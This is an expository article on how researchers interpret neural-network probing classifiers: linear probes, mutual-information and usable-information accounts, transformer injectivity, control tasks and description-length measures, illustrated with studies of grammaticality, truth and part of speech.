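# What it means for neural network activations to encode a concept: probing, causal and informational accounts

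## Activations, probes and the question of encoding

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a neural network's input, such as whether a sentence has a plural subject, from the numbers the network computes while processing that input. They do this to find out what information those numbers carry. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, dates the first such studies to 2015, when two groups predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Others soon applied the method to machine translation and computer vision. Probes are now a standard tool, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) lists toxicity, truthfulness and deception among the properties people use them to monitor.

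When a probe predicts a property well, researchers commonly conclude that the network *encodes* that property. Whether this follows depends on what "encode" means, and people use the word in several senses.

### From a sentence to activations

A language model of the transformer type, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, so that the vector at a verb can come to depend on a noun five words back. A multilayer perceptron then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole step as a sum:

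activation after the layer = activation before it + output of attention + output of the perceptron

An activation, written h, is the vector at one layer and one position for one input. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model examined in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers. Researchers have to choose which activations to look at. The last token is a natural choice for a property of the whole sentence, because each position in models of this kind can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

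Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, treats the network as two parts divided at h. The layers below compute h from the input, and the layers above compute the output from h. This simplification is useful, although in a transformer other positions also carry information from the lower layers to the upper ones.

In probing, a concept is a property Z of the input or of what the input is about. Barez and colleagues define the word more broadly, as a reusable unit of information that need not have a human name. But a probe needs labels that someone can write down.

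The rules of English determine some of these properties, while others depend on facts about the world. "The key to the cabinets" has a singular subject under those rules, even though the noun nearest the coming verb is plural. "The city of Paris is in France" is labeled true because of where Paris is. Since the network computes h from the wording alone, its activations can correlate with the truth about cities only because earlier training on text stored some geographical information in its weights.

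### Training and scoring a linear probe

The researcher starts with labelled inputs. For number, a suitable set would look like the one in *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), which was built for a different kind of experiment. It has 600 singular and 600 plural prompts, pairing "key" with "cabinets" and "keys" with "cabinet". For truth, Poulis and colleagues use true and false statements about which country a city is in. The researcher runs every input through the network, records h at the chosen layer and position, and stores it with its label, after which the network is no longer used.

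A linear probe has one weight for each entry of h, plus a constant b. It predicts that the input has Z if

w·h + b > 0, where w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Geometrically, this is a flat boundary through the space of activations, with Z on one side. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, and when Z is truth, researchers call w a "truth direction".

To find good weights, the researcher turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), which exceeds one half exactly when the score exceeds 0. The cross-entropy loss is then −log₂ p for an input that has Z and −log₂(1 − p) for an input that lacks it. For example, a toy activation h = (1, 1) and a probe with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5 give a score of 1.5 and a p of about 0.82. If the subject is plural, the loss is 0.29 bits; if it is singular, the loss is 2.45 bits. The more confident the probe is in a wrong answer, the larger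 the loss. An optimiser adjusts w and b in small steps until the average loss over the training inputs stops falling. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the average activation from every h and then omit b.

A probe should be scored on inputs it did not see in training. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 1,600 points in general position however they are labelled, even at random, so perfect accuracy on the training inputs may be no evidence that the activations encode the concept.

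Researchers usually train many probes. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes for 12 concepts at every layer of two models, at each of 19 stages of the models' training. How well a probe works depends a good deal on the layer. Poulis and colleagues could separate true from false statements about cities almost perfectly from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, but a good truth direction for arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" appeared only much deeper in the network.

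A held-out score still needs a baseline. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. With two equally common labels, guessing gives 50%, but that is a weak baseline because the wording of the inputs may reveal the answer without any network. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a stronger one, a classifier given only the words and short word sequences of each statement. On most datasets of true and false statements, this classifier does little better than chance. In one test, the training statements were about cities and the test statements were negated claims about translation. The classifier scored 0.50, compared with published accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 for probes on two Llama-2 models, so those probes pick up more than surface wording.

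### Grammaticality in 25 models

*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) uses this method to test whether activations separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The usual test compares the probabilities a model assigns to the two, but critics object that a sentence can be improbable for many reasons besides bad grammar. Li and Kim used activations to avoid this problem. They examined 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, and took h from the final layer, at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence.

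Li and Kim use a "mass-mean" probe, which is even simpler than the one above because it needs no loss function or optimiser. The researcher averages the activations of the grammatical sentences, does the same for the ungrammatical ones, and subtracts the second average from the first to get w. After centring, the probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if w·h is greater than 0. In the first experiment, Li and Kim fitted this probe to 1,600 sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 datasets that each target a particular grammatical contrast.

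Li and Kim call a probe successful on a dataset if it beats a probe fitted to shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points. Probes fitted to shuffled labels have an accuracy of about 50%, so a successful probe needs at least about 55%. The success rate ranged from 13.4% of the 67 datasets for the smallest model, Pythia-14m, to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. For every model except Pythia-14m, probes succeeded on at least 27 datasets. In a later experiment on five of the strongest models, mean accuracy on English was 66.6%.

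So the signal is modest, but Li and Kim ran several tests to find out what it reflects. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error appears at "likes", and probes worked on the activation at that word but not at the word just before it. When they fitted a probe to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, making probability a misleading cue, accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model. Grammaticality probes succeeded on 11.2% of tests involving contrasts unrelated to grammar, such as plausible against implausible events or true against false statements, compared with 55.9% when both fitting and testing concerned grammar. Probes fitted to English also worked to some extent on five other languages, with little loss in the Llama models and a steep loss in two other models.

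Li and Kim conclude from these results that grammaticality is "robustly encoded" in a wide range of models. "Robustly" fits the large models better than the small ones. It is harder to say what "encoded" means. Li and Kim note that grammatical information in the activations need not reach the model's output probabilities, so they cannot mean that the model acts on the information. Yet they also offer the result as evidence about the syntactic *knowledge* of language models, which sounds like a much stronger claim than that the activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences can be separated.

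### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a network, the vehicle is a pattern of activations, and the content might be that a sentence's subject is plural, or that Paris is in France.

Writers on neural networks use "feature" both for parts of a network and for the properties those parts represent. Iwan Williams, in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), collects examples from a well-known 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues. The paper says that "features are connected by weights", which places them inside the network, but also that some neurons recognise "dog related features, including heads", which belong to dogs. The two senses are easy to confuse because each part is paired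 with a property and shares its label. But confusing them conflates the question of which concepts a network represents with the question of which parts of the network represent them. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for something inside the network, and require that it both predict the concept and make a causal difference to the model's behaviour. A probe's success shows only that its w predicts the concept, which is not enough to make w a feature in this sense.

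"Representation" is also ambiguous. In machine learning it often means any activation, whatever the activation does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for an inner component whose *function* is to guide behaviour by carrying information about something. The sentence "the layer-12 representation encodes grammatical number" may therefore report a correlation between number and a vector, or explain how the network makes verbs agree with their subjects. Using "activation" for the vehicle and "concept" for the content helps distinguish the two claims.

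Harding takes the vehicle of representation to be the whole pattern of activations across many inputs, because a single vector is uninformative without a scheme for decoding it. The same pattern can also carry several contents at once, so a probe for number and a probe for sentence structure may both succeed on it. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes the contents of activations from the contents a network stores in its weights, and probes give direct evidence only about the activations.

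### From a successful probe to an encoded concept

The inference at issue has one premise and one conclusion:

- A probe trained on activations at some layer predicts Z, well above chance, on inputs it has not seen.
- Therefore the network encodes Z at that layer.

Researchers readily infer from a probe's success that a network encodes a concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* says that a practitioner can learn from a probe's score "whether a concept is encoded, not how it is encoded". *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) calls linear probing a standard tool for "reading off" encoded information. Belinkov quotes some early papers that also concluded from a probe's failure that the information was missing. His review finds that researchers also describe success as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining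 these terms.

The gap between the premise and the conclusion depends on what "encode" means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways scientists and philosophers talk about representation into three levels: an inner state may merely carry information about something, it may carry useful information or hold it in a usable format, or the system may actually use it. The gap is small if "encode" means only that a state carries information, but large if it means that the system uses that information, and the inference can then fail in several ways.

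A probe's score measures how well that one probe performs on a finite test set. This differs from mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about Z that comes from knowing h, taken over a whole distribution of inputs.

Another question is how much the probe itself contributes to the result. Belinkov reports that probes recover a significant amount of information even from networks with random weights, so the probe or the raw input may account for some of the success. A further question is what we learn from the fact that the successful probe was linear. Many researchers take this as a sign of how networks store concepts in general.

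Confounds are another problem, because a correlation can hold throughout a dataset, including the test portion, without any lawlike tie between h and Z. In the 1,200 prompts about keys and cabinets, the second noun always has the opposite number to the subject. A probe that read the second noun's number and flipped it would score perfectly on held-out prompts from the same set, but would fail on "the keys to the cabinets". Similarly, Poulis and colleagues found that the layer-4 truth probe that did so well on statements about cities gets them almost exactly backwards when they contain "not".

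Even when a concept can be reliably decoded from a network's activations, the network may not rely on it, as Wang and colleagues point out. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) broke the activations of a small model, Pythia-70M, into simpler components and looked for those that mark plural nouns. Only some of the components they found affected the verb when altered.

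Finally, a probe's test accuracy does not distinguish the probe's errors from the network's. Suppose a probe for grammatical number gives "plural" for a sentence whose subject is singular. The probe may have misread an activation that correctly encodes the subject as singular, or the network may have processed the subject as plural and be about to produce "are". Harding holds that a network represents a concept only if the second kind of mistake is possible, at least in principle.

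## What a probe's accuracy proves about information

Under one definition, activations encode a concept to the extent that knowing them reduces uncertainty about it, measured in bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) adopts this definition and uses probes to estimate the mutual information between activations and a concept. A successful probe sets a lower bound on that information. But Pimentel and colleagues also found that, under this definition, we know whether the activations encode the concept before training any probe.

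### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a concept Z is the average uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activation:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability that Z has the value z, and the sum is over all values of Z. If half the sentences in a set have singular subjects and half have plural ones, H(Z) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If 95% have singular subjects, H(Z) is only 0.29 bits, because "singular" is nearly always the right guess.

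The conditional entropy H(Z|h) is the average uncertainty that remains once h is known. To get it, take the entropy of Z among inputs that share an activation, then average over activations, giving common ones more weight. Mutual information is the difference:

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

Suppose a toy network's activation, h, has two equally common values. The subject is plural 90% of the time when h takes one value, and singular 90% of the time when it takes the other. Knowing h reduces the uncertainty about the subject's number, Z, from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so h carries 0.53 bits of information about Z. It would carry 0 bits if h and Z were independent and 1 bit if h always determined Z.

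Nobody can do this calculation directly for a real network. An activation with 4,096 entries almost never appears twice in a dataset, so we can't count how often it appears with a plural subject.

### Why a good probe guarantees some information

A probe gets around the problem by supplying its own probabilities. For each activation it outputs q(z|h), its estimate of the probability of each label, and the cross-entropy loss from the previous section scores that estimate. Pimentel and colleagues show that the expected loss has two parts:

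expected loss = H(Z|h) + expected KL(p‖q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits added to the probe's average loss because its probabilities q differ from the true probabilities p. It is never negative. Suppose 80% of the inputs with a certain activation have plural subjects. A probe that gives "plural" a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.72 bits on these inputs, which equals the true uncertainty and is the lowest loss possible. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.92 bits, and 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit.

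The expected loss is therefore an upper bound on H(Z|h), which gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − expected loss

For example, Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to predict the part of speech of English words from the activations of BERT, a transformer from 2018. The entropy of the 16 tags was 3.61 bits and the best probe's loss was 0.23 bits, so the activations carry at least about 3.38 bits about part of speech.

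Many studies report only accuracy, but that is enough for a bound. Suppose Z has two equally common values and a probe is right on 95% of inputs. Build a second probe that gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever label the first one picks and 0.05 to the other. It pays −log₂ 0.95, or 0.074 bits, when the pick is right and −log₂ 0.05, or 4.32 bits, when it is wrong:

0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.29 bits

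So the activations carry at least about 0.71 bits of the possible 1. This lower bound drops to 0.28 bits at 80% accuracy and to about 0.08 bits at 66.6%, the mean accuracy that Li and Kim reported for grammaticality in English.

The second probe is needed because a probe's own loss can give a much worse bound than its accuracy does. If the first probe gave a probability of 0.999999 to every label it predicted, each mistake would have a loss of about 20 bits, and the average loss would be almost 1 bit. That loss would guarantee almost no information, although the probe's predictions guarantee 0.71 bits. The guarantee also depends on the balance of the labels. If 95% of subjects are singular, a probe that always predicts "singular", regardless of h, is 95% accurate. H(Z) is then 0.29 bits, the same as the second probe's loss, so the guarantee is zero.

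### The limits of the guarantee

The bound applies to the expected loss over a whole distribution of inputs. A researcher has only a sample, so the loss has to be estimated on held-out inputs, and even that estimate has a margin of error. With 400 test sentences, an observed accuracy of 95% is uncertain by about two percentage points either way, and a true accuracy of 93% would guarantee only 0.63 bits.

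The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that the test inputs came from. An activation that registered only the second noun would carry a full bit about the subject's number in the prompts about keys and cabinets, but it might carry none in ordinary English. Mutual information is a statistic of the joint distribution of h and Z, and the relation between them need not hold for any lawlike reason.

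A probe's failure proves much less than its success. A high loss may mean that H(Z|h) is high or that the probe's probabilities are far from the true ones, and we can't tell which from the loss alone. Suppose h has two independent entries, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and an input has Z exactly when their signs differ. Then h determines Z and so carries 1 bit of information about it. But no linear probe can classify all four cases correctly, and the one with the lowest expected loss assigns Z a probability of one half on every input.

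Probes of a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello gave a similar result. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while linear probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. Knowing whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, and whose turn it is, is enough to work out its colour, so the poor scores for colour did not mean that the information was missing. One of the early groups that Belinkov quotes on failed probes allowed for this, adding that the property might just not be encoded "in a useful way".

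Pimentel and colleagues concluded from this asymmetry that a researcher who wants to estimate mutual information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a lower loss gives a tighter bound. This contradicted the common advice to keep probes simple so that they do not learn the task themselves. In terms of mutual information, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and activations that contain the answer.

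### The argument that the guarantee is too cheap

The same paper contains an argument that undermines the whole exercise. It starts from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem which says that computing something from a signal cannot increase the signal's information about anything else. If s is a text and h = f(s) is the activation the network computes from it, then

I(Z;h) ≤ I(Z;s)

Anyone who has the text can compute h from it and then predict Z as well as someone who was given h.

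Suppose f is one-to-one, or *injective*, so that different texts always produce different activations. Then h determines s, so the inequality I(Z;s) ≤ I(Z;h) also holds, and the two quantities must be equal. The activations therefore carry exactly as much information about Z as the raw text, whatever Z is and whatever the network has learned.

If this is right, mutual information cannot distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, or layer 1 from layer 30, provided both keep texts distinct. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, note that a scheme which gives every sentence its own arbitrary number would carry as much information about any property as BERT does. The result is particularly odd for truth. Each statement in a set about cities has a fixed label, so a lookup table could recover the label from the string of letters "The city of Paris is in France".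 The string therefore carries full information about its own truth, even for a reader who knows no geography.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own definition, looking for syntax in the activations is "nonsensical", since the activations contain as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

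Pimentel and colleagues' experimental results do not match their theory. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's activations determine which word they belong to, so in theory they cannot carry less information than the fixed vectors. Yet the estimates for part of speech favoured BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish the estimate for BERT was 0.13 bits lower than for fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of approximating the ideal decoder from finite data. If so, the estimates partly reflect how easily a probe can extract the information, which the theory does not account for.

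### Do real models keep every text distinct?

The argument holds only if the map from texts to activations is one-to-one. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this because there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves it for an idealised version of the transformers that generate text from left to right. The proof does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions.

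The proof considers the squared distance between the last-token activations of two different prompts, as a function of the network's weights. The network's components are real-analytic, a kind of smooth function, so this distance is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume, which a random draw has probability zero of landing in. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights gives the two prompts different activations. Random initial weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability one. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the same weights separate all of them, also with probability one. A step of gradient descent does not map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume, so the result still holds after any finite amount of training.

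The theorem is compatible with the fact that parts of a transformer discard information. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that normalisation and other components are many-to-one as functions on vectors, and that language models count as invertible only when restricted to actual inputs. The vectors that texts produce are a tiny, scattered subset of those a layer could receive, and by the theorem, no two texts end up at the same vector.

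Tests on real models mostly support the claim that different prompts produce different activations. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no pair within one millionth of each other, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took ten prompts with especially close activations and added every possible next token to each. In each of two small models, this gave over 343 billion pairs, again with no collisions.

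But the theorem does not account for the rounding that real computers do. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in deeper layers. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, identify a more serious case, in which a long sequence is compared with a copy that repeats the last token once more. Under certain assumptions about how the network tracks position, the two final activations become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, and eventually the difference is too small for the computer to store. Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, and it began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits.

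These exceptions give little support to the idea that mutual information measures what a network has learned. If texts that share their activations with another text make up 1% of the distribution, the activations lose at most 0.01 bits of information about a two-valued concept. The premise that different texts produce different activations seems close enough to true for ordinary text.

Mutual information does not depend on how much computation it takes to extract a concept from activations. Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from activations, and on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each it got every token right. It runs the network on candidate tokens, one position at a time, until the resulting activation matches the given one. It needs the activations at every position in a layer, and the paper leaves open how to recover a text efficiently from the last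 position's activation alone. Measured by mutual information, a concept counts as fully present even if finding it means running the network again to recover the text and then working out the concept from that text.

### Usable information

The main reply to Pimentel and colleagues is that mutual information was the wrong quantity to estimate. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace it with one that limits the decoder. Choose a family V of decoders, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains after seeing h is now the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can achieve:

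H_V(Z|h) = the infimum, over decoders f in V, of the expected value of −log₂ f[h](z)

Here f[h](z) is the probability that decoder f gives to the correct label z after seeing h. (An infimum is a lowest value that the family may approach without reaching it.) H_V(Z) is the same quantity for decoders that see no activation, and the usable information from h to Z is the difference:

I_V(h→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h)

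Xu and colleagues require that, for any prediction a decoder in the family V can make, V also contains a decoder that makes that prediction whatever h is. A decoder can therefore always ignore an unhelpful activation, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

When the family of probes is restricted, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted text determines the original, so the two have the same mutual information with the sender's plans. But a reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decrypting it creates usable information.

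A network layer can do the same on a small scale. In the earlier example, Z holds when two entries have different signs. No linear decoder does better than one that ignores h, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. Suppose the next layer adds a third entry, the product of the first two. This entry is −1 when the input has Z and +1 otherwise, so a linear decoder can read Z from it with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. The linearly usable information rises from 0 bits to 1, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

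This fits what researchers do when they probe. Training a linear probe is a search for the best decoder in the linear family, and the probe's held-out loss estimates H_V(Z|h) directly. Xu and colleagues prove that, for families of limited complexity, the error of such estimates shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of examples. Mutual information, by contrast, is hard to estimate in high dimensions. If training has come close to the best linear decoder, a poor score is also evidence that the activations contain little *linearly usable* information, though they may contain plenty of other information.

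### The cost of choosing a decoder

The amount of usable information h carries about Z depends on which decoders are allowed. In the example with two signs, it is 0 bits for linear decoders and 1 bit for decoders that can multiply. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding may have high mutual information with a concept but low usable information. Usable information is also directional, so the amount h provides about Z can differ from the amount Z provides about h.

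The theory does not determine which family of decoders to choose. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a correct one, and treat the choice as a hypothesis about the form in which the activations make the concept available. That seems reasonable, but it means a linear probe can show only that the activations encode number for linear decoders, and the network's later layers are not linear decoders.

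Once the family of probes and the distribution of inputs are fixed, the number of usable bits is a fact that anyone can try to estimate. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) quotes Gallistel and King, who called the subjectivity of a different measure "deeply unsettling". That measure takes all its probabilities from an observer's beliefs, so someone who wrongly believes that two unrelated variables are related would, by this measure, gain information about one from the other. Usable information avoids this defect because it averages the loss over what actually happens, and for two unrelated variables it is zero.

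Pimentel and Cotterell instead limit the number of labelled examples the decoder learns from. They measure how much information a learner can extract after seeing a given number of examples, so a concept counts as more accessible if a probe can learn it from less data. With very few examples, BERT's large vectors can make predictions worse, because the learner overfits and does less well than it would using only the overall frequencies of the labels. Under suitable conditions, the measure converges to usable information as the amount of data grows without limit. They attribute the odd result of 2020 to the assumption that the true probabilities are known, so Pimentel had come to share much of the critics' view.

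More recent work also treats the information in training data as relative to an observer. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of pseudorandom number generators. These are short programs whose output is thought to be indistinguishable from coin tosses by any efficient algorithm that lacks the secret starting value. Whether the output is random or highly structured depends on the observer's computing power.

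### Part of speech in deeper layers

Hewitt and colleagues applied the concept of usable information to correct a finding about where networks encode part of speech. Earlier researchers had trained a probe on each layer and subtracted the score of a baseline probe, which received only the word's input-layer vector, before the network had used any context. Part-of-speech information seemed to decline in the later layers when measured this way.

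Subtracting the baseline's score can hide information that a layer adds. Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a baseline probe on the input vector alone scores well. Context matters for words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. If a layer encoded part of speech only for such ambiguous words, its probe would score below the baseline. The subtraction would then give a negative result, although the layer would encode just what the baseline lacks.

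*Conditional probing* avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe sees the input vector B together with the activation h, and the other sees B together with a vector of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates

I_V(h→Z | B) = H_V(Z|B) − H_V(Z|B,h)

which is the usable information that h adds to B. The activation gets no credit for repeating what the input vector offers, and no penalty for leaving it out.

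Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to apply both methods to RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT with twelve layers above its input layer. The old method showed part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the decline came from information that was also available from the input vector, and that the information not available there persisted much deeper. In ELMo, an older model with two layers above its input layer, the old method gave 0.20 bits for the first of these layers and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20.

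The correction narrowed the gap between RoBERTa's layers for grammatical relations between words, but the trends for named entities and sentiment stayed the same.

If every layer keeps texts distinct, mutual information is the same at every layer and could not have revealed any of these trends. The trends describe what a linear probe can decode, so the word-level information that seems to fade from RoBERTa's later layers may still be there in a form that such a probe cannot decode.

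## What linear decoding adds, and what the probe itself contributes

The amount of usable information in an activation depends on which decoders the researcher allows, and most researchers allow only linear ones. Some do so as a precaution, because a linear probe can compute little on its own. If it succeeds, the structure it relies on was presumably already in the activations. Others use linear probes because they think networks store concepts linearly.

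### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues trace the current version to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, but it owes a lot to earlier work on word vectors. In some sets of word vectors, the difference between "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman", as if a single direction stood for gender. The pattern doesn't always hold. One set of vectors completed 75% of such analogies correctly on one test but under 30% on a larger one.

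The strong version of the hypothesis is that networks represent every concept they use as a direction, and the weak version is that they represent some concepts this way. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but Lee and colleagues point out that hardly anything could refute the weak one, because its defenders can always reply that it didn't cover the concept in the counterexample. They propose making narrower claims, each about one concept, one model, one layer and one distribution of inputs. Z is linearly represented in that setting if some linear map predicts Z from h with an expected loss below a chosen tolerance. They treat the claim that the network uses Z as separate.

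A researcher can test this claim with a linear probe. But the definition equates being linearly represented with being linearly decodable, so it gives no reason to care about linear decoding. That reason has to come from the precautionary argument. Belinkov quotes an early paper that warned that a more complex probe might infer "features that are not actually used by the network".

### How much a linear probe can fit

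The precautionary argument assumes that a linear probe is weak. Three points on a sheet of paper, not all on one line, can be labelled "yes" or "no" in eight ways, and a straight line can separate the yeses from the noes in all eight. The four corners of a square can be labelled in 16 ways, and a line works for 14 of them. The two exceptions are the earlier example, in which an input has Z exactly when two signs differ, and the same labelling with the yeses and noes swapped.

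Thomas Cover proved the general result in 1965. For N points in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can produce is

2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)]

This holds for points in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on one line. If N is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2^N, the number of possible labellings. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can therefore fit any labelling of 4,097 activations.

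The probe can often still fit random labels when there are more points than that. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) notes that the expected maximum number of randomly labelled points a flat boundary can separate is twice the number of dimensions, counting the probe's constant b as one extra dimension. For d = 4,096 that makes 8,194 points, at which the probe can fit exactly half of all labellings. The fraction drops sharply around this number, from almost all labellings at 7,800 points to fewer than one in 100,000 at 8,600. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that the count is lower if the points are not in general position. These figures are therefore upper limits for real activations.

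Testing on held-out inputs exposes this kind of fitting, but those inputs are rarely new in every respect. The same words appear in the training and test sentences, so a probe that learns which label goes with which word can do well on both.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can learn such word lists. They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo to predict part of speech, using 45 tags and nearly 40,000 sentences. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition throughout. English grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word from its activation and memorise its tag. Because words recur, it can then succeed on held-out sentences too.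 Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer therefore added only 0.1 points on the real tags but more than 20 on the random ones. This is a good argument for preferring the linear probe, but 71.2% on random tags is still high for a decoder that is supposed to contribute nothing of its own.

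The larger probe's errors suggest that the probe itself was also combining separate pieces of information. It often mislabelled singular proper nouns ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that it detected signs of plurality and signs of a proper noun separately and then combined them, which a linear probe is less able to do.

Researchers can also limit a non-linear probe in other ways. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular method at the time, but it slightly lowered the non-linear probes' selectivity for part of speech.

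Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Probes may be more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

### Description length

Hewitt and Liang had to adjust the size of their probes by hand to get high selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, looked for a measure that would not depend on such choices. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything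 sent and continue to the end. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total is

length = t₁ log₂ K + the sum, over later blocks, of −log₂ p(correct labels)

where p comes from the probe trained on all earlier blocks. If the probe can learn the concept from a few examples, nearly all later labels are cheap to send. A word list compresses badly, because each new word costs extra bits.

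Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits to encode and the random tags took 515. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still took 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. In a second version of the method, Alice sends the probe itself, so training removes units that take more bits to send than they save. On the first layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, and the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

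They also compared trained ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. On a similar part-of-speech dataset, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained first layer and 95.7% for the random one. Encoding the labels took 462 kilobits given the word vectors alone, 294 given the random layer and 192 given the trained one. Description length therefore separates the trained and random layers much better than accuracy does. The drop from 462 to 294 kilobits also shows that an untrained layer can make part of speech considerably easier to decode.

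### Later work on these controls

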